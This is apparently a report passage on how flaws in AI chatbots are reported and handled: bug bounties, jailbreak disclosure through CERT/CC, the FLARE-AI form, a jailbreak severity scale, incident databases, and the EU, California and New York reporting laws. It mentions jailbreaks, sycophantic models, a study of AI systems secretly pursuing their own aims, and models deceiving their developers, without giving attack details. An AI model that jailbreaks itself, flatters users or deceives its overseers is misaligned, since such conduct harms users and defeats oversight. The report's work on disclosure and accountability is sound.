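Developers' main argument for excluding jailbreaks and harmful output is that a bounty should lead to a fix. A programmer can often repair a security hole by changing a few lines of code and then confirm that it is gone, but a model's tendency to invent facts can't be fixed that way. Google says that completely preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible, and that fixing problems with a model's content takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

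Vendors give other reasons more often. Piao and colleagues found that eight vendors excluded flaws with no demonstrable effect on security, and seven said the supposed flaws were normal model behavior. Four thought the risk was low, and only two said they could not patch the problem. Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is true when someone gets a chatbot to swear, but not when someone gets help with a weapon to use on other people.

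Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the claim that jailbreaks take long to fix. They note that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. In November 2023, an updated GPT-3.5 resisted most of the popular forum jailbreaks, which fits their argument. Anthropic's biology bounty exists to test classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. A developer can update classifiers without retraining the main model.

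The argument is stronger for hallucinations and for errors in languages with little training text. Paying for each of a thousand reports of invented court cases would be expensive, and the reports would all point to the same weakness. Developers still need to know where such errors are common, but they could collect reports without paying for them and look for patterns. Piao and colleagues similarly recommend that vendors at least monitor reports of unsafe content.

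Developers also cite the need for secrecy. A public programme for biology jailbreaks would invite many strangers to try to get weapons information from a model, and a few might keep what they found. Checking applicants' experience and limiting them to set questions reduce that risk, but the experience check also excludes talented newcomers of the kind Pliny once was.

### Machine-written reports

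A language model can write a convincing bug report in seconds, even for a flaw that doesn't exist, and bounty staff have to spend time checking it. In July 2026, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

Suppose a team receives 100 reports a month, 20 of them valid, and needs an hour to check each one. Then 900 machine-written reports arrive too, 18 of them valid. The team could find almost twice as many flaws, but it would need ten times as many hours, and a valid report might wait weeks behind invalid ones. Rejecting everything written with AI would save that time but miss the 18 flaws. It would also be unfair to people who use AI to write in English about a failure in their own language.

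Anthropic's former disclosure policy required a working demonstration of each flaw and allowed staff to close AI-written reports that were false or purely theoretical. Piao and colleagues found two vendors with rules on researchers' use of AI, and one of these vendors required researchers to disclose it.

OpenAI, by contrast, now pays more for good reports. Since November 2026, a high-quality report of a security flaw can earn a multiple of the base reward, for example if it includes a reliable demonstration that isolates the bug. OpenAI's engineers also use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes, so AI can help to check the bad reports that people produce with it.

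The flood of reports is a good reason to ask for better evidence, but it can't be why developers first excluded jailbreaks and false answers, because OpenAI already excluded model safety issues in April 2023. It could make developers reluctant to widen what their bounties cover now. A report that a model gives bad medical advice in Yoruba is harder to check automatically than a demonstration of a security hole, and the developer would have to find a Yoruba speaker before rejecting it.

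Private schemes and loyalty rewards favour people the company already knows. OpenAI's new loyalty scheme has five tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones. A professional bug hunter can work up through the tiers, but a doctor or a deaf user who finds only one serious flaw will report it at the lowest tier.

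## Reporting forms and coordination between developers

A bug bounty brings a flaw to one developer, but other developers' models may have the same flaw. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' chatbots has to find and fill in the right form at each company. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

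Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability. OpenAI, for example, treats reports sent through its content form as confidential between the company and the person reporting. That person may also not realise that other companies are affected. Lauren McIlvenny, a security specialist quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, said that people who spot a problem in one system aren't looking across all the others.

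### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems before designing FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form. Four belong to AI developers and the rest to security organisations, incident databases and other bodies. The table compares seven of the 12 with FLARE-AI. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, helps companies fix software vulnerabilities, and MITRE ATLAS collects reports of attacks on AI systems.

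| Form | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content | OpenAI's | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Google, AI products | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| Anthropic | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
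| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. The researchers identified five recurring problems:

- Many AI researchers don't know which forms exist, or what will happen to a report after they send it.
- It is often unclear which flaws a form accepts, and organisations classify flaws and harms differently.
- Long forms put people off, while short ones leave out details that developers need.
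- Organisations rarely pass reports on, and they have no common format that would let each other's software read them.
- Few systems give guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence of a flaw.

Between June and August 2025 the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. Recipients also wanted to know whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, a question only CERT/CC and Google asked.

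The experts included 14 academics and nine people from AI companies, but nobody from a patients' group. Most of the organisations were in North America and Europe. The form therefore reflects the needs of security researchers better than those of many communities that find flaws in everyday use.

### Reporting wrong drug advice in Swahili

Suppose a patients' group in Tanzania asks two chatbots in Swahili how often to take a common drug, and both recommend too high a dose. Both answer correctly in English. The group could report both chatbots at once through FLARE-AI, which has eight steps.

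The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If nobody has taken the wrong dose, the group answers no to all three and the problem counts as a hazard. If a patient has fallen ill, it counts as an incident. In both cases, the group can skip the questions about attackers.

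In the second step, the group identifies the two chatbots and can leave contact details. It can choose "unknown" if it doesn't know which model a chatbot uses.

The following steps cover the flaw and its effects. The group can choose physical harm from a list, say who is at risk and attach screenshots with a note on each. It can rate severity separately for one person and for society, because academics pointed out that a small harm to each user may be serious when it affects millions of people. It can also explain how to reproduce the answers and say whether it plans to publish them. The form shows the companies' policies to help the group work out which rules the advice may have broken.

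In the last step, the group downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. Based on the earlier answers, the form lists suggested recipients, such as the two developers and an incident database.

Longpre and colleagues list a field for the reporter's country but none for the language of the conversation. The group could mention Swahili in its description, but a developer sorting reports by field might not notice that complaints from Tanzania, Kenya and Congo had the same cause. Attaching a translation and a pharmacist's opinion would help the developer check the advice.

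FLARE-AI can prepare reports for developers, security agencies, coordinators and flaw databases. Its designers don't mention medicines regulators or health ministries, which could warn patients while developers worked on a fix. The group would have to contact the regulators and ministries itself.

### FLARE-AI since its launch

The researchers released FLARE-AI on July 1, 2026, as a demonstration. Anyone could create and download a report, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. The researchers would have to send reports to any others themselves.

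Zhu and colleagues gave no usage figures at the launch. The evidence from users comes from earlier trials, in which security researchers tried prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found. The researchers pointed out confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether the form leads to more reports or faster triage.

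OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the project's design, but that doesn't oblige them to act on the reports. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part.

### How CERT/CC coordinates disclosure

CERT/CC has coordinated disclosure since 1988. A FLARE-AI report sent there goes into VINCE, the centre's system for handling vulnerabilities. Specialists review the report and, if they think it is warranted, contact the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models. The finder and the companies keep the details private for a limited time while the companies prepare fixes. CERT/CC then publishes a vulnerability note and can assign a CVE number, a shared identifier for the flaw.

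The finder gives up the chance to publish immediately. In return, no company can keep the finding secret forever, and the finder doesn't have to contact each one.

This kind of coordination works less well for chatbots than for ordinary software. CERT/CC can tell people which version of a program has a security flaw and which version fixes it. But a developer can change a chatbot without giving it a new version number, so outsiders may not know whether or when the developer fixed a flaw.

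The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) also can't make companies answer. Its notice VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, lists seven companies that CERT/CC contacted before publishing the notice on April 25, 2025.

| Company | Date notified | Days before publication | Statement in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Dated March 27 |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
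| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X | April 8 | 17 | None |

DeepSeek replied that the problem was a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in its system's architecture, and that it would keep improving its protections. The CERT Coordination Center recorded no statement from the other six companies, but it wrote that various companies had provided statements and altered their services, without naming them. Some of the six may have fixed the jailbreaks quietly, but users can't tell from the notice which chatbots are safer.

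### When to tell the developer first

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, doesn't always warn developers before it publishes. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws.

To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable. Attackers must also be able to use it to cause harm soon, and the developer must have a specific, feasible way to fix it. Universal jailbreaks can qualify. Transluce generally tells the developer about such a flaw first and publishes within 60 days, unless the two agree to wait longer while the developer makes a real effort to fix it. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could be affected.

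For behavioural flaws such as sycophancy, hate speech and poor responses to people with mental health problems, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. Keeping a flaw secret for a time achieves little if nobody knows how to fix it. Publishing early can also help people choose a safer product, often without helping attackers much.

The Swahili drug advice would probably count as a behavioural flaw. An attacker would gain little from hearing about it, and patients who knew could stop relying on the chatbots. The group might still give the developers a day or two to check the finding, because a false alarm could make people distrust correct advice. Waiting 60 days would be hard to justify. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of its release, so that delay would have kept the problem secret until long after the model was gone.

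Some flaws don't fit neatly into either category. Transluce classes the sexual grooming of minors as a behavioural problem, but publishing the exact prompts could help abusers. It reserves the right to withhold details that would do more harm than good, and to keep some test prompts private so it can check whether a fix really works.

Transluce may also publish without first notifying a developer if that developer offers no safe harbour or has retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a practical reason to protect the people who test their models.

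### Who is protected by a safe harbour

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers' usage policies forbid probing models for harmful output. Someone who asks a chatbot for weapons instructions to see whether it refuses therefore risks losing their account, even if they intend to report the result.

A safe harbour is meant to remove that risk for good-faith research. But developers that offer one for security research often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so a jailbreaker may not know whether the safe harbour applies.

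A developer can also promise researchers protection only for work on its own products. A researcher who finds a flaw in one chatbot and wants to test for it in four others may need protection from five companies. Without it, the safest choice is to report the flaw to one developer and not test the other chatbots, which makes shared flaws harder to discover.

Ordinary users may not benefit from safe harbour at all. The Tanzanian group probably broke no rules by asking about medicine, but a teacher might break them by repeatedly asking a chatbot about self-harm to find out what it would tell a pupil. The teacher might never have heard of safe harbour, and could post the worst answer online before contacting the developer. A promise to "researchers" who follow a disclosure programme might not cover the teacher.

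Developers have reason to be careful about promising more. Someone who really wants weapons instructions could claim to be testing the safeguards, and the conversation may look identical to a real test. Reporting the result quickly is good evidence of honest intentions, but the developer may have suspended the account before the report arrives. It could at least restore the account after reading the report.

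Anonymous reporting gives people some protection but makes it hard to ask them follow-up questions. A conversation's identifier can help a developer find what went wrong but can also reveal whose account it was. FLARE-AI's designers changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original sounded like an admission of wrongdoing by the person reporting.

New laws may not help much. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that none of ten American state bills included a safe harbour for researchers who use AI to look for security holes in other software. One of the bills, in Michigan, would require large developers to treat cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk, and a researcher using AI to examine a system could easily look like an attacker.

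### What the largest developers share with each other

Some developers exchange findings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

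The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to access a model without authorisation, and dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols by February 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum keeps the scope narrow so that the teams working on these risks get useful information rather than many less relevant reports. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The arrangement must also comply with antitrust law and protect trade secrets. Companies would probably share less if sharing information could expose them to lawsuits or count as an official incident report.

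These are good reasons for limiting the agreement, but the limits leave large gaps. DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X, three of the seven companies on CERT/CC's list, are not participants. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced AI. The Swahili advice might technically qualify, since the agreement covers flaws that affect a model's "intended functionality", but all the examples of flaws involve attacks.

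Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to reveal how much members use the agreement. The Forum says the agreement has led to concrete improvements, but someone who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI can't tell whether Anthropic will hear about it.

### The proposal for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would take reports all year, check who sent them and grade the severity of each jailbreak. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the flaw. Afterwards, the finder could publish and receive a reward from a fund that developers paid into. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks it received and how long developers took to fix each model.

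The US government has a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which AI can help to find, but it does not cover failures of the AI models themselves. In a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House told the Treasury to set it up to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that the scheme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

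The time needed to assess reports is an obvious difficulty. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. Stenberg (2026) said in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours or days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Curl ended its bug bounty in February 2026 after receiving a large number of poor AI-written reports. The quality later improved, but the reports kept coming.

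If a clearinghouse received 1,000 reports a month and spent four hours on each, it would need about 25 full-time staff. It could still save work overall, because ten developers checking the same reports separately would spend 40,000 hours a month, compared with 4,000 at the clearinghouse. The actual saving would be smaller, since each developer would still have to test its own models.

A leak could also do a lot of damage, since the clearinghouse would hold details of unfixed flaws. FLARE-AI limits this risk by not storing reports centrally, but an organisation that grades flaws and coordinates fixes has to keep records.

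Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that keeping software vulnerabilities secret matters much less than it used to, because attackers can find them with their own AI. The same may be true of some jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Keeping one more jailbreak secret would do little to protect those two models, but a leak would matter more for a model whose safeguards were hard to beat.

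### Grading severity

A clearinghouse would need a common way to decide which flaws are most urgent. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, it was modeled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities.

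The grade depends on four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker could already do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak that let a model discover it would have been severe if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The developer can raise the final grade above the calculated one but can't lower it.

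That rule makes it harder to play down a jailbreak, but the developer could still give it low scores on the four questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting finders appeal to an independent expert. A developer that overruled the expert would need its leaders' approval, and the decision would appear in published statistics. A clearinghouse could do the grading instead, although it might hesitate to anger the developers that funded it.

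The draft scale can't grade most of the failures that patients, lawyers or disabled users find. The Swahili drug advice gives attackers no new abilities, so it would score zero however many people it harmed. FLARE-AI's separate ratings for individuals and society suit this failure better, but the group itself would have to estimate the harm. A clearinghouse that accepted such reports would need pharmacists and Swahili speakers as well as security experts.

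A chatbot's advice can get worse again with the next model, so the clearinghouse could keep the group's questions, with answers checked by a pharmacist, and use them to test every developer's new models. This would also show which other chatbots made the same mistake, including ones the group had never used.

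## Incident databases and legal duties to report

A developer can leave a patients' group's email about a model failure unanswered without anyone else noticing. If the failure is recorded in a public incident database, journalists, researchers and regulators can see it too. A few laws also require developers to report certain failures to the government. But the largest databases and these laws mostly cover harm that has already happened, whereas communities often find a flaw before anyone gets hurt.

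### How an event gets into the AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs. The form asks for a source's web address, title, author, date and full text. Human editors then decide whether the source describes a new incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give them five questions to ask:

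- Did a specific event take place?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help to cause the event?
- Did the event cause harm, or come close to causing it?
- Is the evidence adequate?

One good source can be enough for the database to record an incident. Editors prefer primary documents such as court filings and recall notices, followed by independent reporting. They accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. A patient who received dangerous advice in a private conversation would therefore usually have to publish it, or interest a journalist or lawyer in it, before the database could record it.

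The editors write a short description, using words such as "allegedly" where the facts are disputed. They attach later articles or lawsuits about the same event to the existing entry. A separate event can count as a "variant" if the same system caused similar harm in a similar way.

The database also keeps reports of "issues", its term for harms that have not yet occurred or come to light. Under its editorial rules, many of the findings described earlier would count as issues or fall outside the database.

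| Finding | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An invented case in a court filing | Incident | The error affected a legal proceeding |
| An invented case that a lawyer removes from a draft | Not an incident | Nobody relied on it |
| A test in which a model recommends insecticide in Hausa | Issue | Nobody acted on the answer |
| A jailbreak on a public forum | Issue | Nobody is known to have caused harm with it |
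| Claude Code's decline in 2026 | Usually excluded | Degraded performance needs a serious consequence to qualify |

The decline of Claude Code was one of the best-known community findings of 2026, but the number of complaints alone would not have been enough to get it into the database. In their advice on service outages, Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to use scale as a substitute for harm. A report that a programmer had lost a client's data because of one of the bugs would have been more likely to be accepted.

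### Four databases compared

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses software to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. To merge duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries most similar to a new one, and a model checks whether any of them match it.

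AIAAIC is an independent register of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects evidence of how general-purpose AI systems fail. The totals in the table come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), and the information on anonymity comes from Longpre and colleagues.

| Database | Main sources | What counts as an entry | Size in 2026 | Anonymous reports |
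|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Articles and documents that people submit | An event in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did | 1,460 incidents | Yes |
| OECD monitor | News articles that software collects | An event in which AI caused harm or plausibly could | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | No |
| AIAAIC | Reports sent through a form | An incident, hazard or vulnerability | Unclear | No |
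| AVID | Testing tools, security records and companies' reports | One documented failure, with evidence | Unclear | No |

The OECD's total is six times that of the AI Incident Database, but it can include the same event more than once. The OECD monitor's software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later story can become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

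AVID is the best fit for a flaw that someone finds by testing, because a report doesn't require a news story or an injury. Its recent additions include results from Inspect, the software for which Faruna wrote his test of Nigerian languages, so a test like his could lead to an entry. But most of the other recent sources AVID lists are security tools and technology companies. AVID has also stopped adding "vulnerabilities", its term for recurring failures, until researchers agree on a definition. It files all new submissions as single reports, which makes patterns harder to see.

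### Who submits reports

Mengesha and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named people, an average of 40 each, and the other 934 were anonymous.

Correspondence with contributors to the AI Incident Database suggests that most read about an incident and then submit the article. One volunteer, Kate Perkins, said she learned of the database from a WIRED article in 2021. She began submitting reports she came across and became an editor the following year.

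Nobody seems to have published how many entries come from affected people. Some of the anonymous submissions may come from them, but a person who sends in 40 articles is more likely to be following the news than reporting their own experiences. The OECD's monitor can't receive reports from affected people until its planned open submission system is ready.

### How much the databases depend on the news

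Submissions to the AI Incident Database are mainly news articles, but also include academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. The OECD's monitor uses only news. Atherton and McGregor expect English-language reporting, wealthy countries and prominent companies to be overrepresented in their database, but there seems to be no good estimate of how large the bias is. Some contributors use translation software to look for sources in other languages. The OECD's software selects articles to summarise partly by the outlet's standing in its own country, which helps only if a news outlet has covered the event.

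Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages at which a harm can be lost before it enters an incident database. Someone has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved and make a record. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If half of the cases that reached each stage got through it, fewer than 2% would end up in the database.

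If a Hausa speaker became ill after following a chatbot's advice, the case could be missed at nearly every stage of reporting. The family might blame the poison and never mention the chatbot, the clinic might not write it down, and journalists might never hear of it.

The study of chatbots and self-harm suggests how much incident databases miss. The researchers found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, three of which were general reports covering many people. They estimated from OpenAI's figures that American users had about 4 million conversations that year in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. This is probably too high, because it applies failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests to ordinary conversations. But even if it were a hundred times too high, there would have been 40,000 such conversations.

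Driverless cars allow a better comparison, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database for 2019 to early 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in exact proportion.

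Many of the missing collisions were probably minor, and the database isn't meant to include every minor collision. But driverless cars get a lot of press coverage in English. The database is likely to miss a larger share of failures that get less coverage, such as those that affect speakers of Igala or people with aphasia.

McGregor, an author of both studies and the editorial guide, heads the organisation behind the database. The studies' criticism of its coverage is more convincing because he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its gaps.

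### How long entries take to appear

Abraham and colleagues found that incidents involving driverless cars were reported after an average of 170 days. A few very late reports account for much of that delay, and the median is only about 17 days under the statistical model they fitted. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), the median since 2021 was one day.

The deepfake figure may be too low because when editors can't establish when an event happened, they may use the date of the first public report, which makes the delay look like zero. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims, notes that reports can take days, weeks or months to enter existing databases.

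These delays are also measured from the harmful event, though a community may have known of the flaw long before. For example, psychiatrists' concern about chatbots and delusions appeared in print in August 2023, but there was no incident to record until a patient came to harm.

### Whether developers use the databases

The AI Incident Database is meant to help developers avoid repeating past failures. It may do so, but no developer appears to have said publicly that an entry in any of the four databases led it to fix a model. In its presentation *AI incidents analysis and trends*, the OECD names policymakers and researchers as the main users of its monitor.

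Incident databases don't necessarily alert developers to reports about their models. Longpre and colleagues found no arrangement for sharing or coordinating reports at the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC or AVID, so developers have to search them for reports. An entry usually consists of a short summary and some news articles, which seldom include the exact prompt and model version that engineers need.

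An incident database entry based on a news story will rarely be the first a company hears of a problem, because reporters usually question the company before publishing. MIT Technology Review questioned OpenAI before publishing the article behind the AI Incident Database's entry on GPT-4o's Chinese spam phrases. OpenAI had not publicly explained the phrases when the database recorded them, and it apparently still hasn't.

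Databases can be more useful for drawing attention to a pattern, because developers who ignore a database may still notice press coverage of it. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post on deepfake fraud. Four days later the Guardian reported that such fraud was happening "on an industrial scale", and its headline called the post a study. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the public wants such judgments and that they need to be made carefully.

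Piao and colleagues found that companies tended to clarify their policies on AI flaws only after related incidents had appeared in the database. This doesn't show that the companies read the database, since the same incidents were in the news.

### What the laws require

As of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had laws that required reports of AI incidents specifically, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The table summarises the main duties in each law.

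| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most urgent cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
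| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Safety incidents of similar gravity | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours |

The EU's definition of a serious incident is the broadest, covering deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk, though the model behind it may be powerful enough for Article 55 to apply.

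Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update* reports that negotiators agreed in May to move the date for systems such as hiring and credit-scoring tools to December 2, 2027. Callahan (2026) reported in *EU's AI Act 'Teeth Pulled' by Digital Omnibus* that the delay was settled by the end of July. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

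DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* (2026) explains that the postponement concerns Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, but Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so companies probably won't have to report under Article 73 until those rules apply. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

A less prominent rule in Chapter III could matter more to communities. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider if it identifies a serious incident. A bank or school would then have to pass on what it had learned, whereas most of the channels described so far depend on somebody choosing to do so.

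Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophe, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They also include deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model or the loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

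The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues write that both state laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

### Whether a small community's finding would qualify

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. People who file a report have to explain why the event qualifies. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

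A Hausa speaker could use this channel to report that a model had recommended eating insecticide, but the report would not meet the definition, even if one person had followed the advice and died. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon would be closer to what the law is about, but discovering one wouldn't normally count, because the law mostly requires harm to have occurred.

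A failure that affects a small community is more likely to be reportable under the EU's definition, because one death or one breach of fundamental rights can be enough. For example, if a hiring tool rejected applicants who use speech-generating devices, and this broke discrimination law, the provider would probably have to report the failure even if it affected only a few people, once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

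The applicants might not know that AI had rejected them, though. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch raised a similar concern about the postponement in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), warning that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. Anyone who does suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

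Reports under these laws may not help other communities or developers much. Mengesha and colleagues point out that different parts of the EU system receive the reports and that nobody has to combine or publish them. California keeps individual reports confidential but must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. A group in one country could therefore spend months documenting a failure that a regulator in another country already knows about.

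### Does a duty to report make developers listen?

Supporters of mandatory reporting can point to driverless cars in California. Abraham and colleagues found five sudden shifts in the state's collision reports, only two of which also appeared in the AI Incident Database. Companies also had to report how far their cars had driven, so the state could tell whether a rise in collisions came from worse driving or just more driving. No AI developer has to publish how many conversations users have with its models in Hausa.

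Regulators could also act on what they learned. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its driverless operations and several states investigated. Abraham and colleagues attribute the strong response to the industry's structure, in which a few identifiable companies operate fleets under government permits. The largest AI developers are also few and easy to identify, but they don't need a permit for each model. A death is also hard to ignore even without a reporting law, so the Uber case is weak evidence that such a law would make companies pay more attention to minor complaints.

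The main argument against a duty to report is that it could discourage developers from finding out about problems. Under Article 73, the deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of a serious incident, and under SB 53, from when it discovers one. A company that never investigates complaints may therefore never trigger either deadline. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) thinks the risk of liability also makes it politically harder to collect reports of accidents and malfunctions than reports of security flaws, on which companies already cooperate.

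Several proposals try to reduce this incentive. Abraham and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends an agency that could investigate incidents itself and a system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) says a de-identified channel would let engineers describe failures without fear of retaliation.

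There seems to be no study of whether reporting laws have changed how AI developers record complaints, and the laws are too new for one to show much. For now, the laws probably affect everyday complaints less than either argument implies. A developer gains nothing under the California and New York laws by discarding a complaint about bad medical advice in Swahili, but the laws also give it little reason to read the complaint, because their reporting thresholds are so high.

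Both arguments will matter more in Europe when Article 73 of the AI Act takes effect, because a single complaint could then reveal a reportable incident. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after release, so a company that avoided looking for failures could be breaking the law. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't specify how to analyse the data. A provider could track only the average error rate, which could easily hide a failure that affects a small group.

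## How long acknowledgment takes

Legal deadlines in the EU and California run from the day a company learns of an incident, but by then a community may have known of the flaw for months. The acknowledgment lag is the time from the community's first dated record of a flaw to the developer's statement that the flaw is real. Few cases have both dates, and the measured lag can range from days to years depending on the events chosen.

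### When the clock starts and stops

| | Event | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Start | First post about the flaw | It may be only a suspicion, or it may be in a private group |
| Start | First reproduction by someone else | People rarely record the date |
| Start | First formal report to the developer | It leaves out the time users spent looking for somewhere to report |
| Stop | Private reply to the person who reported the flaw | Outsiders can't see it |
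| Stop | Public acknowledgment | A developer may fix a flaw without announcing it |
| Stop | Fix | It may be partial, and users may not know when it happened |

The time from the first post to a public acknowledgment shows how long users waited for the developer to confirm that they were right. A better test of a reporting channel is the time from a formal report to a private reply, because the developer can't reply until it receives a report.

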